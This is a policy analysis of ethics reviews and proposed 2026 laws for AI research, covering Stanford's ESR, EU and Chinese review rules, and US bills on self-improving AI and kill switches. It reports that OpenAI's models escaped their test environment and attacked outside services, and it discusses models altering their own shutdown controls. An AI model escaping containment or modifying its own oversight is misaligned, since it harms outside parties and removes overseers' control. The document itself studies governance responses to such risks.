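US universities already have institutional review boards, committees that protect people who take part in research. But federal rules tell these boards that they "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the results, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. An AI project without human participants may therefore get no ethics review at all. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process they created to fill this gap, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). Their partner was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards research grants within the university. A proposal goes through five steps:

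1. The applicants attach a short statement of the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also explain what principles would reduce those risks and how their research design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, but the applicants do not see the score.
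4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks the other teams to respond to its comments.
5. The panel's chairs work with those teams until they have a reasonable plan, and the ESR sends HAI its recommendation.

The panel's exchange with the researchers takes one to two weeks. If the two sides cannot agree, HAI's leaders decide, according to Stanford's instructions to applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*. Researchers must complete the process to receive the money, but HAI could fund a project that the panel opposed.

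Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, much as EcoHealth did when NIAID asked about its chimeric viruses. The ESR therefore began requiring applicants to explain what they would do about each risk.

### What the panel changed

In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every project. Panel members raised risks that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed proposals, including most of those the panel cleared at once.

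Bernstein and colleagues describe several of these exchanges. One of the large projects planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups, and to work with experts on fairness in education.

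Another team was developing a noninvasive way to sense stress at work. The panel asked how the team would stop employers and repressive governments from using the technology for surveillance. The researchers first described how they would protect their own data, which did not answer the question. They eventually agreed to explain in every paper what privacy features their design had and why those features mattered. This is a weak safeguard, since a company could copy the sensor and ignore the advice.

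A later case is closer to the dual-use reviews in biology. Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to NSF, describes a team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the ESR statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then developed a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

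### What the researchers thought of it

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Every respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, and 58% said that it had influenced the design of their research. The second figure is imprecise because there were so few answers, and *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%. Everyone whose proposal the panel had sent back would take part again voluntarily, but 37% of those whose proposals it had cleared at once would do so only if HAI required it.

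The interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer said the team might make privacy its main research question. Six others expected to make a change but were at too early a stage to name it. Five saw no effect, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

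Several researchers also found the instructions vague and asked for examples or training. A medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped the team decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, which was the hardest part. HHS's reviewers had to make the same judgement under P3CO, and they never explained how they made it.

This is encouraging evidence that AI researchers will tolerate a review, but it does not show that the review prevents harm. The ESR's creators ran the study, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. They had no comparison group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. A few participants had applied to HAI because of the ESR, so they probably cared about ethics already. The survey left out the large grants, where the panel had intervened most. 73% of respondents thought the ESR made public criticism of their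 project less likely, so some may have valued it partly for protecting their reputations.

The panel's support for all 41 projects is also hard to interpret. Bernstein and colleagues see rejection as a last resort and want the panel to coach researchers. This approach suits projects whose problems a team can fix by collecting better data or adding a privacy feature. But nobody has seen how the ESR would handle a project that was too dangerous to do at all.

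### Stanford's later record

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for grants worth more than $67 million. HAI's letter does not include updated figures on how many proposals the panel sent back or how many researchers changed their plans. The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, reports that the ESR had also begun to receive requests from researchers outside the grant programme, and that its staff were expanding it to other areas of engineering and technology.

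Stanford HAI still requires the review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, and applicants must add a one-page ESR statement to a two-page proposal. That is a small burden, but HAI has little chance to check whether researchers keep their commitments. The original plan was to revisit each project's commitments when the researchers filed their annual grant report. The 2026 grants last only a year, and the final report is due after the work has ended. HAI asks that the report cover findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not mention the ethics commitments.

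There is little evidence from elsewhere to fill these gaps. AI conferences have run ethics reviews, and in 2021 NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted several others conditionally. ICLR screened 190 papers with ethics flags for its 2023 conference. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), which follows flagged papers as their authors resubmit them, notes that earlier studies did not consider whether ethics reviews shape research. Conference reviewers also see a project only after the experiments are over, as the journals did with the bird flu papers.

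### The European Union's ethics appraisal

The European Union runs a much larger system. Applicants for its research grants fill in an ethics checklist, and proposals in line for funding after the scientific evaluation then go through an ethics review. At the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists and their teams, staff first decide whether a proposal needs a full screening by two or more outside experts. The most serious or complicated cases then get a deeper assessment. The experts can clear a project, clear it on conditions or, very rarely, reject it.

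Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*, studied ethics reviews under Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020. They covered 8,482 proposals for ERC grants, research fellowships and doctoral training networks. Ethics experts cleared 58% of the proposals only on conditions. In those proposals, the experts found about 18,300 ethics issues, while the applicants had declared about 8,000. In the physical sciences and engineering, the group that included computing, the experts found more than three times as many issues as the applicants had declared.

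The comparison probably makes applicants look worse than they are, because Buljan and colleagues left out the proposals that the experts had cleared outright, including those where the applicants had handled every issue properly. Even so, the EU's experts, whose job is to look for what applicants have missed, found a lot in the proposals that were included. That is a reason to be wary of any trigger that relies on researchers to declare their own risks, as the 2026 pathogen policy does.

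For ERC grants, researchers had to meet about three-quarters of the conditions before signing the grant agreement, but for fellowships and training networks, more than 99% were due after signing, when the funder has less control. The experts also required an independent ethics adviser for 9% of the projects, which gives the funder a source of information besides the researchers.

The Horizon 2020 checklist had sections on human participants, embryos, personal data, animals, the environment, military use and misuse, but none on AI. The checklist for Horizon Europe, the successor programme that began in 2021, has one. Its questions cover whether an AI system could discriminate against people, influence or replace human decisions, harm society or the environment, or form part of a weapon. In the final question, applicants can mention any other ethical issue the system raises.

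Horizon Europe's founding regulation also bars funding for research aimed at human reproductive cloning, heritable changes to the human genome, or the creation of human embryos solely for research. These exclusions are much easier to apply than the US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, because a reviewer can usually tell from a proposal whether it involves human cloning. The regulation does not exclude any kind of AI research. The ERC helped support the Red Queen Gödel Machine, so European reviewers may already be seeing proposals for self-improving systems.

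### China's second review by experts

China's AI ethics rules apply whether or not a project has a grant. They cover universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026). A privately funded laboratory in China would therefore fall under them, while Stanford and the EU can review only the projects they fund.

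China's general science ethics measures of 2023 require a review of research on people or animals, and of other work that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Ten government departments adopted separate trial measures for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them in early April. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* explains that the science ministry coordinates the policy, while the industry ministry and other departments carry it out.

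An organisation's own AI ethics committee does the first review, or the organisation can pay an approved service centre to do it. China Electronics News, an industry newspaper, lists three kinds of AI development that must then go to outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect human behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
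- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The organisation applies for the second review itself. Most organisations apply to local authorities, while state enterprises and institutions under the central government go directly to the responsible ministry. The authorities appoint experts, who check whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. They must answer within 30 days. The original committee then bases its final decision on their opinion and normally checks the project again at least every six months. If the risks change significantly, the organisation must repeat both reviews.

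This procedure improves on P3CO because the experts have a deadline and a project that becomes more dangerous has to go back to them. But like P3CO and the dual-use rules for universities, it has the weakness of relying on somebody inside the organisation to recognise that a project belongs on the list.

Political control is also part of the rules' purpose. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of an earlier draft, summarises the aim as confirming that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The category for systems that influence public opinion fits that aim. A funder elsewhere could adopt the deadlines and the repeat reviews without this category.

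The AI measures are too new to judge by results. In May 2026 China's industry ministry started a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the growing risks that prompted it.

### What US grants ask for

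The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could create something similar to the Stanford review at the national level. Section 10343 directs NSF to build ethical, social, safety and security considerations into its merit review, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) from UIDP, an association of universities and companies that do research together.

Two years after the act passed, NSF was still working out how to do this. It asked for public advice on 27 August 2024 (Guston and Daemmrich, 2025, *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act*), and the American Educational Research Association sent comments that December (AERA, 2024). It is unclear whether NSF has since added the requirement to its instructions for applicants.

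NSF judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that applicants have little reason to mention possible harms, because funders word such criteria in terms of public benefit. A researcher who discloses a danger that rivals leave out could lose funding to them. Stanford avoids part of this problem by sending the ESR only proposals that HAI already wants to fund, though the 2026 call lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

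In its letter to NSF, Stanford HAI recommended extending the broader-impacts section to cover harms. Reviewers would ask how the project could harm society, how the team would detect such harm, and whether the team was qualified to reduce the risk. HAI thought adding one or two reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than setting up a separate process. That would save money, but a panel that mainly rewards scientific promise would then judge the project's dangers.

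Other US agencies rarely set terms for AI in their grants. For *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (grant solicitations) from 2009 to 2024. Of the 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, only nine (about 2%) had review criteria or restrictions specific to AI.

The nine varied widely. The Energy Department asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box" methods for treating polluted water. The most useful precedent is a 2018 Justice Department notice on tools to combat human trafficking, which required researchers to submit their AI prototypes for an outside audit. A funder of self-improving AI could use a similar condition to test agents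 without relying on the researchers' own reports.

Bateyko and Levy excluded defence and intelligence agencies, and the archive they used did not contain notices from NSF or NIH. Their 2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the agencies most likely to fund self-improving AI. It does suggest that the rest of the government does not yet routinely add AI terms to grants.

White House policy helps to explain this. A 2024 memo on how agencies should manage AI risks expressly exempted grants, and its 2025 replacement does not cover them either. Yet biosecurity rules under the same Biden executive order as the 2024 memo did apply to grants. Bateyko and Levy note that agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. When local officials used grant-funded cameras with facial recognition to watch and evict tenants, the housing department could ban automated surveillance only in later grants,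 because the existing ones had not prohibited it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* proposes that applicants disclose how they plan to use AI, with more detail for high-risk settings, and that the White House budget office add AI risk assessments to the general grant rules. Agencies would put AI experts on their judging panels and monitor projects after the award. Congress could require agencies to cut off grantees who broke the AI terms repeatedly or seriously. The Federation also wants agencies to avoid burdening applicants with disclosures about routine uses, which would matter in AI research because nearly everyone in the field uses a coding assistant.

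### Loss of control and rapid capability gains

Most of these schemes were designed to address AI that treats people unfairly, exposes their data or is deliberately misused. Stanford HAI found that bias came up as a risk in 80% of the projects it funds, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. The common risks did not include systems escaping their operators' control or quickly becoming much more capable.

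| Scheme | Harms it mainly looks for | Would it pick up self-improving AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford ESR | Bias, misuse, inequality, loss of privacy | Only if an applicant or panel member raises it |
| Horizon Europe appraisal | Harm to research participants, data misuse, discrimination, military use | Only under the general questions on social harm and other issues |
| China's AI measures | Harm to well-being, unfairness, lack of controllability | Possibly, as a highly autonomous system |
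| NSF under Section 10343 | Ethical, social, safety and security risks | Depends on how NSF words its instructions |
| AI terms in the nine US notices | Undisclosed, unexplainable or inappropriate use of AI | No |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Unreliable AI, civil rights violations, threats to public safety | Only if agencies class it as high-risk |

China's ethics review rules come closest to covering recursively self-improving AI. Reviewers must consider "controllability and trustworthiness", according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and high autonomy can lead to a second review. But the second review is for autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk, which seems to fit a self-driving car better than an agent that improves a training method. Officials could treat a powerful agent with internet access as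 a safety risk in itself, though the description does not require them to.

A proposal like Prime Intellect's study, in which agents search for a better way to train a small language model, would probably pass all of these reviews easily. It involves no human participants or personal data and does not obviously disadvantage any group. An applicant could fill in the Stanford and European forms honestly without mentioning that the agents might speed up AI research.

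The Stanford instructions also leave a gap for accidents that harm outsiders during the research. Under these instructions, the institutional review board handles risks that arise during the research, while ESR applicants should concentrate on what happens afterwards, for example when a company sells the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment while research was still under way and attacked outside services that had nothing to do with it. A review board that protects research participants would not consider such an accident, and the ESR instructions steer applicants away from it.

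Stanford could close this gap by adding loss of control to the common risks in its instructions. That might work quite well, because the toxicity team discovered the danger of its own algorithm by working through the examples there. Judging the answers would be harder. Two professors can decide in a week or two whether a team has thought about biased data, but they would need specialist help, and perhaps a test, to know whether a coding agent could escape the system meant to contain it.

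## Bills that would bind AI developers whoever pays

China's ethics rules apply to private laboratories because the rules do not depend on grant funding. In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would also bind private laboratories in the United States. The strictest would ban AI systems that improve themselves, while milder ones would make companies report incidents or give the government more information about automated research. The White House preferred a voluntary agreement with six companies.

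Some of the pressure came from employees of leading AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP points out that the signatories gave no specific evidence that full automation was close or dangerous, and that "pacing" could mean many different policies.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

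The most direct ban on self-improvement is in the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. Khanna gave CNBC a summary of the bill, and Stan (2026) set out its main points on 29 September in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Khanna had not yet introduced the bill, and Stan's outlet had not seen the text.

Khanna's bill would prohibit recursive self-improvement. It would also prohibit any model that can alter its own main goals, the barriers that contain it or the means of switching it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Self-improvement could therefore become legal under supervision, whereas reviewers under the 2026 pathogen policy can never approve dangerous gain-of-function research.

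It is fairly easy to tell whether a model has altered its own shutdown controls, but recursive self-improvement is much harder to define, and Stan's account of the summary doesn't define it. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) uses the term for a system that proposes, makes, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. Under that definition, the ban would stop very little today, but a looser definition could stop much of the work at the leading companies. The paper reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company adopts, and that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development.

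The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license both training and deployment, set standards for testing and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips these companies use. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. A company would need a training licence before the work begins, at about the same point as a grant-stage review, even if it used its own money.

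Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. NIAID had no such independent source of information in the EcoHealth case. The auditors would still need enough expertise and access to internal models to notice when a research agent had started to change how it makes improvements.

Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. A funder can only withhold money or bar an organisation from future awards. But criminal law needs clearer definitions than grant conditions, because engineers have to know which experiments are illegal.

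Khanna told CNBC that the bill drew on talks with AI safety non-profits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and not on requests from AI executives. The companies are therefore less likely to have shaped the rules to suit themselves, but they also know best which parts of their research AI already does.

### The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban a level of AI capability, "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk, which calls it the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, reports that it was introduced on 3 September. Roll Call reports that the two had only announced the bill earlier that month, and that it still had no number when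 they unveiled it on 23 September.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until new safety rules are in place. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write them, with advice from a scientific board. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Like grant proposals, the plans would let the department see a dangerous project before it started. The final approval would help less because models can do harm before public deployment, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they attacked outside services in July.

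The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The last of these could cover far more than recursive self-improvement. The 27-billion-parameter model that rewrote some of its own weights would qualify, although it is not superintelligent. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could ban some that already exist unless the final text defines these characteristics narrowly.

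The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants the US and China to agree on limits, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Bills to measure, stop or limit the work

Two House bills with sponsors from both parties are narrower. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, says federal evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human had reviewed.

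That last figure would be useful to a regulator or funder, because human review separates ordinary automation from the most worrying kind of self-improvement. But the bill works through testing agreements between the government and companies, and it would authorize evaluators to "request" the figures. Whitesides describes it as applying "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators", so a company that refused to sign an agreement might escape it.

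The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with models that have already become dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security could order top AI companies to shut them down or slow them, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu adds that they would have to preserve forensic records. EcoHealth could not produce such records when NIH wanted to check the Wuhan experiments. An order might come too late to prevent an escaped model's first attack, but it could limit the damage.

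California may act before Congress does. On 7 December, a state senator introduced a package that KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes what is probably the same package, but with a limit instead of a moratorium. Under that limit, the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote only a certain share of their computing power to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the share every quarter. Independent checkers would verify monthly safety reports.

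Officials could tighten or loosen a cap of this kind as evidence comes in. But someone would have to decide which computing counts as self-improvement, and a company could try to label an experiment as ordinary product testing. Because the cap is a percentage, a company with twice as many chips could also do twice as much of the restricted work.

### IFP's conditional approach

IFP rejects an immediate ban. Its version of pacing would take effect only if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff out of the riskiest work and into safety research, or into making existing AI more widely available. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today, as long as dangerous capabilities did not jump every day or week.

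For now, IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also wants CAISI to get at least $84 million a year, and the government to develop ways of verifying limits on AI, including a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check. These steps would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small, which is one of IFP's tests for a good policy. Another test is that a policy should not create a regulator whose powers are likely to be misused. That is a reasonable worry about any agency that licenses a handful of companies.

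The weakness of waiting for a threshold is that companies may pass it before anyone has agreed where it is. IFP cites independent tests by Epoch AI that showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026. But Ginns and colleagues describe a later assessment by METR, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about twice their historical rate since October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in the company's research. This evidence covers only one company, but it suggests that the condition in IFP's plan may soon be met.

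### The White House accord

The administration had already shown that it disliked stricter rules. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on frontier AI because he did not like the text. Fortune (2026) reports that he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead over China. He later signed a version that described a voluntary collaboration with AI companies.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading beside the Sanders–Casar bill, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

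- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

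None of these four layers mentions self-improvement. The first could still cover some of its dangers, because it applies during training and includes models that break into other systems. A company could satisfy all four while letting its agents do more and more of the research, if its own controls allowed this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief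 executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Basu also notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, an internal team is a weak safeguard unless the board or the outside auditor can force executives to listen.

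The accord and the bills differ most in what brings a developer under them and when the government could step in:

| Measure | Who or what it covers | When the government could act |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna bill | Self-improving models, with a focus on four companies | Before training and deployment |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and advanced AI | Before development and public deployment |
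| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Companies with federal testing agreements | During evaluation, by asking for data |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Top AI companies | Once it considers a model too dangerous |
| California bill | The five fastest-moving laboratories | Every quarter, by changing the computing cap |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No new power to act |

### How much research a funder would miss

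The main argument for a law is that public funders pay for only a small part of AI research. Federal agencies outside defence spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s. OpenAI alone reportedly spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, an annual rate more than four times the agencies' combined spending.

The comparison is imperfect because the federal figure leaves out defence, which pays for programmes such as MATHBAC. But even if including defence doubled that figure, OpenAI would have spent more in six months than the whole government did in a year. The figures are also old, and the companies have grown quickly since then.

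Most of the larger figures often cited in this debate do not measure research spending. Rugaber and colleagues report that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, much of which will serve customers. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026. That would pay for 15,000 first-phase MATHBAC awards at the maximum of $2 million, but OpenAI also needs the money to run its products.

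The gap between federal and company spending is probably wider for self-improving AI than total research spending suggests. Federal AI money also supports fields such as medical imaging and robotics, while the leading companies explicitly aim to automate their own research.

### What a funder's rule could still do

Publicly funded research can matter despite its small share of the spending. Public money supports university groups, national laboratories and shared supercomputers, and companies with much better models can adopt the methods that researchers there publish. Reviewing publicly funded work could therefore affect what companies can do.

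A funder can also act sooner than Congress. P3CO, the dual-use policies and the 2026 pathogen policy all took effect without a new act of Congress, while the Risky Research Review Act has still not become law. But a president can remove such rules just as easily, as Trump did with the 2024 pathogen policy. Federal agencies answer to the president, so a president who opposes binding rules for companies might also oppose strict conditions on AI grants.

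Public money could also help make a later law enforceable. IFP wants DARPA and NSF to fund research on methods for verifying what AI developers are doing. Khanna's auditors and California's computing cap would both depend on such methods, which a funder could test first on its own projects.

### The recombinant DNA precedent

Funders' rules can also influence people they do not bind. The best example is NIH's 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources. The guidelines applied to researchers with NIH money, but companies had no legal duty to follow them. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

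Many companies chose to follow the funder's guidelines anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were developing human insulin made by bacteria, took their plans for large-scale production to NIH's advisory committee. In 1980 NIH added a formal procedure for voluntary compliance, with protection for trade secrets. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already made the guidelines legally binding in 1977 on everyone who did recombinant DNA work in the city, including companies.

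This is good evidence that norms can spread, but weaker evidence that companies obeyed every rule, since NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories. Companies also had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with NIH's example. They faced a nervous public and the threat of legislation, and approval from a respected scientific committee helped with both. The guidelines became looser over the following years as scientists grew less worried, which made compliance easier.

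AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate, and the September accord shows that they will accept voluntary controls when the White House asks. But the scientists who founded biotechnology companies in the 1970s brought methods and habits from NIH-funded universities, whereas AI companies already have the strongest models and have written their own safety frameworks. They would be more likely to copy a funder's rule if it solved a problem they had not solved themselves, for example by providing an accepted test for when an agent has begun to improve how it does research.

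Since 2014, the government has urged institutions outside its funding rules to review dual-use biology research voluntarily. In 2023, officials still could not tell GAO how much of the riskiest pathogen research was privately funded. Without that information, a funder cannot tell whether private labs follow its norms.

### Lost research and China's lead

Opponents of strict laws fear that the country would lose more than it gained. IFP warns that slowing the most advanced AI could delay economic growth and new cures, so governments should not do it lightly. It also fears that doing nothing now could lead to cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres, after a serious accident. Such a ban would hold back medical and commercial uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

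Supporters of controls reply that accidents would slow the industry too. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in a statement published by Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. This may be true of a kill switch, which lets a company keep working, but it is less convincing for a ban or a long pause, when the company has nothing new to release.

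Trump objects mainly because of the race with China. He said in September that "whoever wins AI" wins, according to Roll Call, and he promised to keep the American lead. Casar says some people in the technology industry also oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. They have a point, because a US law could stop American companies without stopping Chinese ones, and China's ethics rules do not specifically restrict self-improvement.

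The sponsors have tried to answer this objection. Khanna's bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements and use targeted export controls, and the Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to pursue an international ban with the State Department. IFP would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the US lead, so that the country could slow down if necessary without falling behind. None of these measures guarantees that China would accept limits. But a lead is less useful if the leading company cannot control its own models, and an escaped AI system would put both countries at risk.

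A funder's rule would probably do little to slow the AI race, because it would not bind the leading companies. It could instead slow safety research. A university team studying how to control a powerful AI agent might wait months for clearance, as tuberculosis researchers have since 2025, while a company ran a similar agent without asking anyone.

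## Which features of pathogen review would transfer

The risk of delay is a reason to copy the pathogen rules selectively. Some of their features address problems any funder has, such as applicants who judge the risks of their own work. Others depend on facts about viruses and laboratories that do not hold for software.

### The case for a dual-use policy for AI

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose extending the DURC framework from biology to research on powerful generative AI. They start from a definition in a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, which covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or technology that someone could divert to threaten public health, farming, the environment or national security. The council wrote the definition for biology, but its wording doesn't exclude software. Grinbaum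 and Adomaitis also point out that language models are becoming cheap to build, much as standardised biological parts once made do-it-yourself biology possible.

One objection to applying pathogen review to AI is that dangerous pathogens usually exist in nature, while people build AI systems. The airborne H5N1 strains are a fair counterexample, because they did not exist in nature until researchers made them. But biologists could at least compare those strains with natural flu viruses, and AI researchers have no natural baseline.

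Grinbaum and Adomaitis then rewrite the seven effects that can make a biology project DURC. Four of the changes show how they do it:

- Making a pathogen more harmful becomes using a language model to write persuasive disinformation or strengthen cyberattacks.
- Defeating immunity becomes outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking software.
- Changing the range of hosts becomes widening the range of people who can misuse the technology, because models are cheap to reproduce.
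- Creating a new pathogen or reviving an extinct one becomes producing new kinds of harm, or automating known ones.

In this form, the effects apply to nearly every large language model, so a funder that used the AI version would have to review most of the field. In biology, they help to single out a few experiments. The list also leaves out AI that improves AI, which was a more distant concern in 2023.

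Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to prohibit the research, and they think voluntary commitments might be enough. Their recommendations include tests for deliberate abuse, independent attempts to make a model misbehave, better training data and watermarks. Most of these apply to a finished model, so they would help a regulator more than a funder judging a proposal.

The proposal to extend the rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC) to AI models acknowledges several weaknesses. DURC rules work mainly through government funding, which the big AI developers do not rely on. Scientists found the biology guidance hard to apply because it used vague terms such as "credible" and "plausible". Limits on publishing models could damage open science, and less established teams might struggle to comply. Reviewers would also have trouble weighing the benefits of a model that has no specific purpose.

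Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) label would have "symbolic and political value", but that is a poor reason to impose paperwork. Their idea of shared responsibility is more useful, because a self-improving agent may combine one company's model, a university's code and a public computing centre's chips, with each organisation controlling only its own part.

Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, begins with an even broader hypothesis, that "most, if not all" AI development needs to come under the DURC regime at once. The literature he reviewed offers weak support for such a rule. Of 169 peer-reviewed papers, 81 explicitly discussed the effects of AI on synthetic biology. Only five papers dealt with generative AI, including one by Grinbaum and Adomaitis. The review also concerns AI that helps people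 engineer organisms, which poses a different danger from AI that improves itself.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics distrust all arguments by analogy. *Against most AI risk analogies* asks why an AI system should be compared with a chimpanzee, which might turn on the people who raised it when it grows up, and not with a golden retriever. The same question applies to comparisons with viruses. Someone who wants strict rules for AI can choose bird flu, and someone who wants loose ones can choose recombinant DNA, where the early fears faded.

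This is a good objection to using pathogens as evidence of how dangerous AI is, but a weaker one to comparing institutions. A funder can learn something about grantees and grants officers from EcoHealth's late report whether or not an AI agent resembles a virus.

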